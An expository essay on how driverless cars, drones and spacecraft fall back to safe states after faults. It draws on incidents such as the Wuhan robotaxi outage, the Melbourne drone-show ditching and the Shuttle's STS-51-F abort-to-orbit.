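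A driverless car has no driver who can get out and look after a collision, so it should have to establish where everyone involved has gone before it moves. If it cannot, it should stay still and call for help. Waiting unnecessarily in a city street delays traffic and carries some risk of another collision, but moving off wrongly can maim or kill someone. This argument is weaker on a motorway, where a lorry may hit a car that waits in its lane, so a rule to stay put after a collision must take account of where the car has stopped.

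California withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

### When a whole fleet stops at once

In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly 130,000 people in San Francisco and disabled the traffic signals across about a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in junctions and blocked major streets, as CBS News reported in *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Fortune (2026) reports that the fleet had 800 to 1,000 cars and impeded emergency vehicles.

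Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a junction without signals, but according to Tech Brew (2026), they are also programmed to occasionally ask remote staff to confirm what they see before proceeding. This precaution works for one car, but during the power cut many cars asked at once while the mobile network was also down, which created a bottleneck for hundreds of them.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. One robotaxi company has 70 remote operators on duty at any time, according to *When Stopping Fails*. If each check takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 800 cars each ask for a check every two minutes, 400 requests arrive each minute, and the queue of stopped cars grows by 260 a minute.

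The cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depots. Waymo later said it was updating them to recognise power cuts better and follow emergency traffic rules, and would train more firefighters and police officers to deal with the cars.

The failure in Wuhan, China, was different because the city around the cars was working normally. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the local fleet had more than 1,000 cars, so about one in ten stopped. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*.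 One passenger saw a message on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction", but videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, as Wang (2026) noted in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stop to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk response and halted them where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the cars had returned to some outlying districts in August, although Baidu had still not published a cause or details of any changes.

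If the lost connection was the cause, the choice of fallback is hard to defend. Losing contact with a server does not affect a car's ability to see, steer or brake. Each car could probably have left the ring road or pulled over, and by Smith's test stopping in the middle lane was a failure of the driving system. The designers may have reasoned that a car without remote support should not keep driving, which is a fair reason to end the trip but does not require stopping in the middle lane.

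The wait for help partly explains why a stop that is acceptable for one car may not be acceptable for a whole fleet. At the earlier invented rate of 0.001 collisions per minute that a car stands in a motorway lane, one car that waits 20 minutes adds 0.02 expected collisions, so 100 such stops on different days add 2. If all 100 cars stop on the same evening, and ten recovery crews each need 20 minutes per car, the first ten cars wait 20 minutes, the last ten wait 200, and the average is 110. The 100 stops then add 11 expected collisions. With a fixed number of crews, doubling the number of stopped cars roughly quadruples the total time they spend in the road.

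Even that assumes the crews can reach them. On 4 July 2026 several robotaxis stalled in San Francisco among the crowds leaving a fireworks display. Tow trucks got stuck in the same congestion, and CBS News reports that some removals took three to four hours. Each stopped car can also make it less safe for others to stop nearby. A fire engine can pass one robotaxi at the kerb, but may not fit through if a second has stopped opposite. Traffic can drive round one blocked junction, but not if the next two are blocked as well.

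Engineers who assess cars one at a time will miss the risk of many stopping together. If each of 1,000 cars had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping on a given evening, the chance of 100 stopping together would be effectively zero. But a shared server, software update, mobile network or storm makes the failures happen together. According to *When Stopping Fails*, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

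Designers' list of faults for each car should record how many vehicles each fault could affect at once. For faults that affect many, the fallback must work without remote staff and leave the lanes open, and the operator needs enough recovery crews for the whole group. If these requirements can't be met, the remaining option is to run fewer cars in the area.

### The record of bad stops

*When Stopping Fails* examines such incidents, using news reports, a California legislative hearing and documents from San Francisco's authorities. In one case, a robotaxi in Austin obstructed an ambulance crew heading to a fatal shooting. The researchers, at the University of California's San Diego and Merced campuses, sorted the incidents by whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control. They concluded that stopping alone does not make a car safe on streets where police officers, firefighters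 and road workers direct the traffic. They want cars to recognise who has authority, follow spoken or gestured instructions and accept guidance from remote staff.

The list has only eleven entries, five of them from a single hearing, and one concerns a delivery robot. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently. The list can show that these failures happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

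In four of the eleven cases, the problem was that a car moved: one drove away from police officers during a stop, one crept forward after an officer had pulled it over, one drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and the fourth was the Cruise car. The researchers describe a pedestrian pinned beneath a robotaxi as a case in which a sudden stop caused more harm, but this does not fit the published accounts of the Cruise collision, in which the pedestrian was dragged because the car set off again. A manufacturer that took the title as advice to stop less often would draw the wrong lesson from these four cases.

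Obeying people at the roadside creates other difficulties. The researchers cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, but under controlled conditions and with a fixed set of gestures. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision involving one of its cars. The car had followed an officer's directions, and the officer was then briefly hidden from view. The car had to judge how long the instruction remained valid as well as understand the gesture.

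### Building places to stop

A car cannot stop on a shoulder if the road has none, however good its software is. García and colleagues propose adding two kinds of stopping place to major roads. An emergency refuge lane runs alongside the hard shoulder and holds several parked cars, leaving the shoulder free. A safe harbour is a small car park on unused land at an interchange, away from the main carriageway and usually behind a barrier.

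To find out how much room a refuge lane needs, researchers had three drivers steer their own cars from a simulated shoulder into a space beyond a parked car. Each driver did this ten times at 10 km/h, ten times at 20 km/h and ten times at 30 km/h. The space needed grew with speed and reached an average of nearly 13 metres for the longest car at 30 km/h, so the researchers recommend at least 13 metres per vehicle. A lane for five cars would then be about 80 metres long including the tapers at each end, plus some room for a tow truck.

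The drivers were human, and their cars had no faults. The lane is meant for cars with serious sensor failures, which the researchers acknowledge may need more space, so their figure is best read as a minimum.

The hard shoulder is the most exposed of the three places and the easiest to reach. Safe harbours are the best protected but can exist only at interchanges. A damaged car driving along the shoulder at 30 km/h takes four minutes to reach a refuge two kilometres away and is at risk throughout, so road authorities have to consider this when spacing refuges. In severe weather, when many automated cars may leave their operational design domains at the same time, García and colleagues expect the hard shoulder to remain the standing solution. The 100 cars that stopped in Wuhan would have filled 1.3 kilometres of refuge lane, at 13 metres per car.

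### Rules for robotaxis that stop

China's regulators responded to the Wuhan failure by suspending new licences for driverless cars, according to people familiar with the decision, quoted in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Straits Times). During the suspension, operators could not add robotaxis or expand to new cities. A draft mandatory standard, completed in June 2026, addresses the suspected cause. It would require an automated car to respond reasonably using only its own systems when its connection is unstable or its remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技.

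California has done the most to collect evidence. Rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to report every "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. Each report gives data that estimates of expected harm have lacked: the speed limit, how many minutes the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time.

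However, the definition does not seem to cover a car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives off by itself, because nobody had to retrieve it. Many of the cars that stalled in the San Francisco power cut might never have appeared in the reports.

The same rules require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and, when officials close an area, to direct their cars to leave it within two minutes (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). That order is of little use for a car that can no longer move or has lost its connection. A more useful provision for those cars gives emergency crews access to a manual override so they can move the vehicle themselves.

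California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can now also restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operating conditions without withdrawing its permit. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had driven into active construction zones, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). That ban was not about stopped cars, but the department could use its power over fleet size to cap the number of robotaxis that a single failure could strand in one district. San Francisco's mayor has also asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars from blocking lanes, and to require tests showing that their fleets can cope with large public events.

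NHTSA (2026), the US federal road-safety regulator, wrote to developers on 8 July about driverless cars that block ambulances or drive into emergency scenes. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The letter set no standard for developers to meet. According to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a bill introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would require a hotline for emergency crews and give NHTSA two years to write minimum requirements for how driverless cars must support their work.

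## Drones: returning to launch, landing or holding position

A stopped car can stay where it is with its power off, but a multicopter, a drone held up by several propellers, drains its battery even when it hovers and usually has to come down within minutes. Its safe state is therefore on the ground, or sometimes in the water, at a spot where it hurts nobody.

The open-source drone autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 offer similar sets of fallbacks, and the operator assigns one to each kind of fault before take-off. Both use "failsafe" to mean a trigger together with its fallback.

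| Fallback | What the drone does | What must still work | What must be clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Hovers on the spot | Position fix, battery, enough thrust to resist the wind | The air around it |
| Land | Descends where it is | Height control, and a position fix to prevent drifting | The ground below |
| Return-to-launch | Climbs, flies straight back and lands | Position fix, stored launch point, battery for the whole trip | The route at the return height, and the launch point |
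| Return along the outward path | Retraces its recorded track | Position fix since take-off, stored track, battery | The track and the launch point |
| Continue the mission | Flies the rest of the planned route | Position fix, battery for the rest of the route | The route and the landing place |
| Cut the motors | Falls | Only the switch-off itself | Everything beneath, including where the wind may carry it |

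Holding position is only temporary, because the drone still needs a way to land if no pilot takes over. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a hover of adjustable length before most other fallbacks begin, so that a pilot can notice the problem and intervene.

Returning to launch has more requirements than landing or holding position. In ArduPilot's *RTL Mode*, the drone climbs to at least 15 metres by default, flies straight to the point where its operator armed it (enabled the motors), and lands there. PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)* has a default height of 60 metres. Both autopilots can also send the drone to a "rally point", a landing place the operator entered in advance.

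ArduPilot's *Smart RTL Mode* returns a drone to launch by retracing its outward path. It records up to three points a second, simplifies them into straight lines and removes any loops. This helps when buildings or trees stand between the drone and the launch point, because the drone has already flown through the gaps. However, the mode is unavailable if the drone had a poor position fix when the operator armed it, and it switches off once the memory for the track is full. Long, winding flights, which benefit most from retracing, are also the most likely to fill the memory.

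Cutting the motors is a last resort. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* calls it "a dangerous option that should not be used in most cases".

When several triggers occur together, PX4 takes the most severe of the actions assigned to them. Its fixed order, from least to most severe, is hold, return, land and cut the motors. This order suits a drone over an empty field, but over a busy road, landing on the spot can be worse than flying home. An operator planning to fly over busy roads should be wary of assigning "land" to a minor fault, because it would override a return that another fault had started.

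### How the trigger changes the choice

A drone that loses its radio link still has a working position fix, battery and motors, so returning to launch is usually sensible, and it also brings the drone back into radio range. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* also offers landing, retracing the path, braking to a halt and continuing a planned mission. Continuing is reasonable if the route ends in a landing and nobody needs to steer, but the pilot cannot intervene if people walk into the landing area. If the link comes back, the drone stays in its fallback mode until the pilot changes it, so an intermittent link cannot switch the drone back and forth.

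The fallback starts only if the autopilot detects that the control link is lost. Some cheap receivers keep repeating the last stick positions after they lose the transmitter's signal, so the autopilot gets no sign that the pilot has lost control.

A low battery limits how far the drone can fly, so both autopilots can respond in two stages. At the first threshold the drone starts a return, while it still has enough charge to reach a good landing site. At a lower threshold it lands wherever it is, because a powered descent onto an unplanned spot is better than a fall when the battery runs out. ArduPilot suggests 20% of capacity for the first threshold. The second has to leave enough charge for the descent, which takes a minute from 60 metres at 1 metre per second. If the drone has a parachute, PX4's development version can instead stop the motors and deploy it at the lowest battery level.

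A battery charge of 20% may be plenty at 200 metres from home and far too little at several kilometres. PX4 therefore offers a trigger that starts the return when the battery's remaining flight time falls to the estimated time needed to get home. Pilots call this point "bingo fuel". If PX4 has no estimate of the remaining flight time, the trigger never fires and the pilot gets no warning. This can happen because nobody entered the battery's capacity, which PX4 leaves blank by default.

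A drone that loses its position estimate cannot return normally or hold over a fixed spot. PX4 falls back from returning to landing to simply descending, depending on how much position information remains. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, named after the algorithm that combines the drone's sensor readings, lands the drone by default and lets a pilot steer on the way down. Steering matters because a drone without a position fix drifts with the wind. If it descends from 60 metres at 1 metre per second in a wind of 5 metres per second, it lands about 300 metres downwind. DroneDJ's *UK drone crash leads to safety recommendations for pilots* (2020) reports an accident in which signal interference disabled a drone's automated flight modes. The pilot made no manual inputs, and the drone drifted with the wind until it hit the roof of a house, though nobody was hurt.

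ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe* lets a drone without satellite positioning fly home on an estimated position for a limited time, after which it lands. According to a reply in the forum thread *Dead Reckoning Stops Early Due to EKF Failsafe*, such estimates last only about 30 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers 450 metres in that time, so the method mainly helps drones that are close to home.

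The right response to crossing a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, depends on why the drone crossed it. Holding position or returning works if a planning mistake sent the drone out, but it may not be able to do either if the wind pushed it out. PX4's development version adds an inner boundary, where the drone can hold or turn back before it reaches an outer one that triggers a harsher action. The gap between the boundaries has to be at least the stopping distance, *v*²/2*a* for speed *v* and deceleration *a*. At 12 metres per second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that is 24 metres, and a tailwind adds to it. According to ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*, a drone in an autonomous mode lands if it loses its position estimate while a geofence is active, because it might otherwise stray far outside.

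By default, ArduPilot returns a drone to launch in a straight line, even through a forbidden zone. PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* describes routes that go around such zones, but PX4 flies straight back if it cannot find one, and the geofence action still applies on the way. If that action is to cut the motors, a drone that only lost its radio link could fall at the edge of a zone.

### When the wind makes a return unsafe

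Suppose a drone is 3 km downwind of its launch point when its radio link drops. It flies at 15 metres per second through the air and has 480 seconds of battery left. The time it needs to get home is

return time = distance ÷ (airspeed − headwind).

In calm air the return takes 200 seconds and leaves a comfortable battery reserve. Against a wind of 10 metres per second, the drone's ground speed falls to 5 metres per second and the return takes 600 seconds. The battery would run out after 2.4 km, so the drone would come down 600 metres short of home, in a place nobody had chosen. With a second battery stage, the drone would make a controlled landing instead, but further from home.

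The return uses the whole battery in a headwind of 8.75 metres per second. If the operator reserves 60 seconds of flight time for the climb and landing, the limit drops to about 7.9 metres per second. A forecast error of 2 or 3 metres per second can therefore be the difference between a safe return-to-launch and a dangerous one.

The pilot gets little warning on the outward flight. With the same wind behind it, the drone flew out at 25 metres per second and covered the 3 km in two minutes, a fifth of the time it would need to get back. It passed its point of no return 2.5 km out, 20 seconds before the link dropped. A battery threshold might not have helped. If a full battery lasts 25 minutes, the drone still had 32% left when the link dropped, and a return triggered at 20% would have begun with enough charge for only 1.5 km against this wind.

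If the ground below is empty, landing at once is better. Otherwise the drone needs a rally point it can reach, which may be further from home. A rally point another kilometre downwind is 40 seconds away, and one a kilometre across the wind is about 90 seconds away. PX4 has a setting that sends the drone home if the battery allows and otherwise to the nearest rally point, provided that point is closer than home. If none is closer, the drone still heads home, and in this example it would come down before getting there.

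Flying faster might also work. At an airspeed of 20 metres per second, the return would take 300 seconds, but only a test flight can show whether the battery lasts that long at the higher speed.

### Obstacles, moved launch points and low ceilings

A return can also be unsafe if the drone flies too low to clear obstacles. ArduPilot's default return height of 15 metres is lower than many trees and buildings. PX4's default of 60 metres clears most of them, but the climb takes longer and can expose the drone to stronger wind. These heights are measured from the launch point, so a drone that takes off in a valley and returns at 60 metres will fly into an 80-metre ridge in its path. ArduPilot can measure height above the terrain instead. ArduPilot relies mainly on air pressure for height, so a fall in pressure of one hectopascal during the flight would lower the drone by about 8 metres. The return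 height therefore needs a margin above the tallest obstacle on any possible route home.

The launch point may have moved. ArduPilot stores the position where the operator armed the drone. If that was the deck of a boat travelling at 3 metres per second, the boat is 1.8 km away ten minutes later and the drone returns to open water. To prevent this, the boat has to keep sending the drone its new position, or the operator has to set a rally point on shore.

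ArduPilot's documentation says the launch point should be unobstructed and away from people, but a field that was empty at take-off may be full of spectators half an hour later. The operator can set the drone to finish its return by hovering up to 10 metres above the launch point, which gives people time to move, but only until the battery forces a landing.

A return usually starts with a climb, so a drone indoors or under a bridge may hit the ceiling or the bridge deck. A drone that takes off in such a place may also have no satellite fix. If it gets its first fix in flight, ArduPilot stores that position as home, which could be the middle of a road or a river. The drone also cannot retrace its path, because that mode needs a good position fix from the start. Landing or manual control is the better fallback for these flights. Landing under a bridge may put the drone in the river, but it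 endangers nobody if the water below is clear of people and boats.

### Many drones at once

A return to launch that is safe for one drone can cause collisions when hundreds attempt it together. At a light show over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour on 14 July 2023, 500 small drones flew about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) says that recalling the whole swarm would probably have caused several collisions. Pilots therefore preferred to use return-to-launch only for single drones or small groups.

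The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 metres per second on the ground, and the pilot knew it was probably windier higher up. Twenty seconds after the launch command, the control software showed 9.9 metres per second, and 85 drones were reporting errors. The pilot did not know the software displayed wind speed, and the software gave no alert when the wind exceeded the limit. The swarm moved out over the water on schedule and encountered winds of up to 18.5 metres per second.

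About a minute and a half after the launch command, the pilot ordered the drones to hold position. The order reached every drone that was still connected, but most could not carry it out. Their motors were already at full power and could not both resist the wind and provide enough lift, so the drones sank into the harbour while the control screen still showed them as holding. Some drones had collided, and at least 11 had crossed the geofence. A drone outside the geofence would try to return, then cut its motors if it stayed outside. In all, 427 drones went into the water, and divers recovered 236.

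By then no good fallback was left. Holding needed thrust the drones did not have, a mass return risked collisions, and landing meant losing the drones in the water. The best chance to stop had come in the first minute, while the swarm was still above its launch site. The pilot told investigators they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the wind reading. The operator has since added several points at which the crew can stop the launch, and it sends up single drones beforehand to measure the wind.

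The harbour was closed to boats during the show, which kept people out of most of the area where drones fell. But the operator calculated the safety distance by assuming that the wind would stay within the drones' limit. The nearest public jetty was about 50 metres beyond the geofence, and the ATSB calculated that drones in twice the permitted wind would have needed a safety distance of more than 100 metres.

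PX4 has a high-wind trigger that can make a drone hold, return, land or cut its motors, but it does nothing by default. Melbourne suggests that "hold" is a poor setting if the threshold is close to the strongest wind the drone can resist.

Before a drone show in Orlando in December 2024, the final flight-path file had not reached the 500 drones and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a child. The pilot continued the show, judging that pausing it and recovering the drones would be more dangerous than letting the rest finish. The remaining drones landed without further incident, which is consistent with the pilot's judgement, but a single case cannot show that pausing would have been worse.

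Landing can also go wrong when one fault affects a whole fleet. During a show in Sydney in May 2026, 89 drones fell into Darling Harbour. According to the operator's statement, quoted in *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026), a change in radio conditions had made the drones' position fixes less accurate and triggered automatic landings. The operator said no drones had left the safety boundary, but a witness described drones smashing onto a wharf within metres of people.

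### A return that the wind defeated

On 19 November 2020, a police drone over the English town of Poole had much the same problem as the drone in the wind example. It flew downwind towards a target 500 metres away. The forecast wind was 24 mph (11 metres per second), just below the manufacturer's limit of 27 mph. According to the AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), a report by Britain's air accident investigators, the wind at 120 metres mostly varied between 25 and 35 mph and peaked at 39 mph.

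One of the drone's two batteries lost its connection 24 seconds after take-off. In response, the autopilot limited the drone's tilt to about 15 degrees instead of the usual 25. A multicopter tilts to move forward, so this also cut its top speed. The user manual did not mention the restriction. The investigators concluded that the drone would not have drifted away if it could have reached its normal top speed of up to 38 mph.

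Seven minutes into the flight, the drone began an automatic return from 633 metres away. It could not make headway against the wind and drifted farther away. At 806 metres it lost its radio link, which would normally trigger another automatic return. After ten minutes, with its working battery at 23%, the drone began to land where it was. It hit the wall of a house and came to rest on an empty first-floor balcony. The investigators said that anyone on the balcony could have been seriously injured.

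Within 71 seconds of take-off, nearly six minutes before the return began, the drone had calculated that the wind was above the manufacturer's limit. The message on the pilot's screen advised flying with caution, and the investigators recommended changing it to an instruction to land as soon as possible. An autopilot could also check whether a return is working. If the drone is still getting further from home after, for example, 20 seconds at full speed, it should abandon the return and look for a landing site while it still has enough battery to choose where to land.

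Switching between fallbacks needs testing too. The AAIB (2019) investigated an earlier accident in Brixton, London, in which wind above the manufacturer's limits pushed a drone out of position. The resulting position warning, combined with an automatic attempt to return home and land, triggered a software error that made the drone land before it was over its launch point, and it came down into a tree.

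## Spacecraft: launch aborts and safe mode

A drone that loses its radio link can hover for a few minutes while its pilot takes over, but a rocket on its way to orbit cannot pause. If its engines stop, it coasts along a curved path back to the ground unless it is already moving fast enough to orbit. Most of the energy needed to reach orbit goes into speed. Lifting a kilogram to 100 km takes about 1 megajoule, while accelerating it to the 7.8 km/s of a low orbit takes about 30. A crew's safe state is therefore somewhere the vehicle still has enough energy to reach, such as a runway, a patch of sea or an orbit. If a failing rocket threatens people below, safety officers may destroy it.

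### The Space Shuttle's four intact aborts

The US Space Shuttle was a winged orbiter with three main engines, an external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. NASA planned four kinds of "intact" abort to return the orbiter and its crew safely after a failure such as the loss of one main engine. The times in this table are approximate because the limits varied with each flight's payload and trajectory.

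| Abort | When the engine failed | Where the flight ended |
|---|---|---|
| Return to launch site | Up to about 4 minutes after launch | A runway in Florida |
| Transoceanic landing | About 2.5 to 5 minutes | A runway in Europe or Africa |
| Abort once around | A short period after about 5 minutes | A runway, usually in the US, after one circuit of the Earth |
| Abort-to-orbit | From then until the engines' planned cutoff at about 8.5 minutes | An orbit lower than planned |

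To return to the launch site, the Shuttle would have had to turn around under engine power. It could not begin this maneuver until the boosters had burned out, about two minutes into the flight, when it was already over the Atlantic and climbing. The crew would have continued outward to use up surplus propellant, then pointed the Shuttle back at Florida and fired the remaining engines to cancel its outward speed and send it back. They would then have dropped the tank and glided to the runway. Every second of normal flight added speed to cancel and distance to cover, and used propellant needed for the return, so after about four minutes the Shuttle had too little left to get back.

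By the time the Shuttle was going too fast to turn back, it had enough speed to cross the ocean. In a transoceanic landing, it kept going in roughly the same direction, shut down its engines early and glided to a runway on the far side. A little later it had enough speed to go once round the Earth, and soon after that it could stay in orbit. NASA's *Flight Procedures Handbook* (1988) sets the minimum for abort-to-orbit at a circular orbit of 105 nautical miles (194 km). In orbit, the crew had time to decide whether to continue the mission or come home.

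The type of fault could change the choice of abort. According to doc.surf's *Space Shuttle abort modes*, crews would have used the transoceanic landing for less urgent failures even while a return to Florida was possible, because the return, though faster, was more dangerous. A cabin leak or a cooling failure could also justify a transoceanic landing until shortly before the engines cut off, since orbit was a poor refuge for a crew losing its air, even though it was a good one after an engine failure.

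The four aborts did not cover every failure. NASA's *Contingency Abort Training Manual* covers the loss of more than one main engine when no intact abort was available. *Space Shuttle Abort Modes* notes that the likely outcome in such cases was ditching the orbiter. No abort was possible while the boosters were burning, so the set of acceptable states *S*(*c*) was empty for a booster failure in the first two minutes. In January 1986 a booster failure destroyed *Challenger* 73 seconds after launch and killed its crew of seven.

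### STS-51-F: an engine shut down by its sensors

Six months earlier, on 29 July 1985, the same orbiter had made the only abort-to-orbit of the Shuttle programme, on mission STS-51-F. Each of its main engines had two temperature sensors on a high-pressure fuel pump. An overheating pump could make the engine explode, so a computer shut the engine down if the readings crossed a limit called the redline. The sensors were thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rises with temperature, and this type had failed on earlier flights.

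NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) reports that one sensor on the centre engine failed 3 minutes 31 seconds after launch, and the computer recognised its reading as bad. The other sensor's reading then drifted upward and crossed the redline, but it was not high enough for the computer to reject it as impossible. At 5 minutes 43 seconds, the computer shut the engine down.

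*Challenger* was then about 107 km up and 510 km from the launch site, too far to return. In mission control, Brian Perry's flight dynamics team had software that recalculated the available aborts every second, and it showed that the Shuttle could still reach orbit on two engines if it shed some weight. Within 25 seconds of the shutdown, the crew had received the order to abort to orbit and started burning off about 2,000 kg of the propellant they carried for manoeuvres in space. If the engine had stopped a few seconds earlier, orbit might have been out of reach, and *Challenger* might have had to land at Zaragoza in Spain.

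The other two engines had the same kind of sensors. After the first shutdown, the Shuttle's computers automatically stopped the redlines from shutting down another engine. Seven minutes into the flight, *Challenger* had enough speed to reach Europe on a single engine, so it was now safer to lose an engine than to risk an explosion. Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, therefore had the crew switch the automatic shutdown back on.

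Just after eight minutes, *Challenger* could no longer lose a second engine, cross to Europe and still drop its tank in a safe area. It now needed both remaining engines to reach orbit, and it had no other safe option. Five seconds later a sensor failed on engine 3, and the engine's remaining sensor began to read close to the redline. Howard called for "limits to inhibit", and mission control told the crew to turn the automatic shutdown off again.

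Both engines ran until 9 minutes 42 seconds, leaving *Challenger* only 34 metres per second short of its target speed of nearly 7.9 km/s. NASA lists its orbit at 173 nautical miles (320 km), and the mission lasted almost eight days.

Howard had good reason to distrust the sensor, because three of the six had already failed and the other engine data looked normal. Engineers later found that the centre engine's pump had probably been healthy too, because its discharge pressure and the position of an oxidiser valve had not changed as they would have with a hot pump. Tom Holloway, who led the flight directors, cautioned that nobody could know whether the last sensor would have shut down engine 3. To trigger a shutdown, it had to give three successive readings above the limit and then pass a logic test.

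Shutting down an overheating engine makes that engine safe, but it protects the Shuttle only if the remaining engines can still take it somewhere acceptable. That was true at seven minutes but no longer true just over a minute later. The engine's computer had no information about where the Shuttle could land.

### A capsule that can leave its rocket

Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that has carried astronauts to the International Space Station since 2020, sits on top of its rocket and has eight escape engines built into its sides, so it can leave the rocket at any time from the launch pad to orbit. In a January 2020 test, an uncrewed capsule pulled away from its rocket about a minute and a half after launch, when a Shuttle crew would have had no way to escape. The capsule came down under parachutes, and the rocket broke up.

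A Crew Dragon's landing site after an abort still depends on its speed. Early in the flight, it lands in the sea off the eastern United States. Later it can come down off Canada or Ireland, and in the final moments it can continue to a low orbit. The capsule needs no runway, but it needs calm enough water and a rescue crew within reach. Launch teams therefore check wind and waves along the route before lift-off, much as NASA required acceptable weather at one or more transoceanic landing sites before launching a Shuttle. In both cases, a healthy rocket may have to stay on the ground because the crew might not have a safe place to land after an abort.

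Crew Dragon's escape engines fill the largest gap in the Shuttle's abort coverage, but they also add a hazard. In April 2019, a Crew Dragon exploded on a test stand as SpaceX prepared to fire them.

### Safe mode between the planets

A spacecraft coasting between planets has much more time to respond to a fault. It needs no thrust to stay on its path, so after a serious fault its software can switch to a fallback called safe mode. The spacecraft turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off instruments and other nonessential equipment, and keeps a receiver on for commands from Earth. It can remain like this for days or weeks while engineers work out what went wrong.

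Safe mode usually relies on the simplest radio link. The Japanese space agency describes the antennas of its Venus probe Akatsuki in *「あかつき」の金星周回軌道投入失敗の状況について* (JAXA, 2010). The fastest antenna could send 32,000 bits per second from Venus, but only within a beam 2.4 degrees wide, so the probe had to point it accurately at Earth. Two other antennas together covered every direction but could send only 32 bits per second. A one-megabyte picture would take almost three days at that rate, but a probe that has lost track of its orientation can still use such antennas to report its condition.

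Like the balancing humanoid's standstill, safe mode needs working equipment. The probe must control its orientation, keep its battery charged and stay within its temperature limits. It must also make contact, which can be slow. Universe Today reported that when Akatsuki was in safe mode in December 2010, it turned about once every ten minutes and could communicate for only 40 seconds at a time.

None of this matters much halfway to another planet, because the probe will be on almost the same path a week later. Safe mode is dangerous when the probe has to change course at a particular moment.

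### Akatsuki at Venus

Akatsuki reached Venus on 7 December 2010. It had to fire its main engine for about 12 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. Less than two minutes into the burn, the probe passed behind Venus as planned and lost contact with Earth, so nobody could intervene.

The burn was already going wrong because salt had clogged a valve that should have let helium into the fuel tank to push the fuel out. According to JAXA's later review (2012), the salt had formed when small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour met inside the valve. Fuel pressure fell by about a third, so the mixture in the engine contained too much oxidiser and burned hotter than the engine's design allowed. After 152 seconds the ceramic nozzle broke, the thrust no longer pointed straight, and the probe began to swing round.

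Akatsuki's software used the error in the probe's orientation and its rate of turn to calculate an index of how much twisting force a correction would take. JAXA set the limit at 5 newton-metres for two of the probe's axes and 2.5 for the third. If the index stayed above the limit for five seconds, the software abandoned the burn and switched to a mode that only held the probe's orientation. It did so at 158 seconds, and the change of mode closed the engine's valves. The probe entered safe mode at 375 seconds. It had achieved about a fifth of the planned braking, so it flew past Venus into an orbit around the Sun.

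The evidence is mixed on whether the rule caused the failure. The engine was still delivering about three-quarters of the thrust it had just before the nozzle broke, according to JAXA's *第24号科学衛星(PLANET-C)「あかつき」の金星周回軌道への投入失敗に係る原因究明及び今後の対策について* (2010). The probe's rotation had also begun to slow in the last two seconds. At that thrust, the remaining braking would have taken roughly 14 minutes instead of the planned 9, and a partial burn might have been enough for a looser orbit. However, the fuel supply was still failing. When controllers test-fired the engine the following year, it produced only about a tenth of its normal thrust, as Lorenz reports in *Back from the brink*. Continuing the burn might have put Akatsuki into orbit, or it might have wrecked the engine sooner.

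The rule's weakness is that the harm from stopping depends on when the fault occurs. During a small course correction in mid-cruise, stopping does little harm because controllers can study the data and try again days later. At Venus, stopping guaranteed a miss, and controllers could not help until the opportunity had passed.

The stop also left JAXA with a usable probe. JAXA scientists Yamazaki and Satoh (2026) describe how Akatsuki spent five years circling the Sun and endured up to 1.5 times the solar heating it was designed for. Controllers dumped the oxidiser, which was useless without the main engine, to save weight. On 7 December 2015 they fired four small thrusters, meant for brief adjustments of the probe's orientation, for about 20 minutes. This time the probe entered orbit around Venus. The orbit stretched to 380,000 km from the planet instead of the planned 80,000, but JAXA's *Venus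 Climate Orbiter “AKATSUKI” Operation Completed* (2025) reports that the probe made observations for more than eight years.

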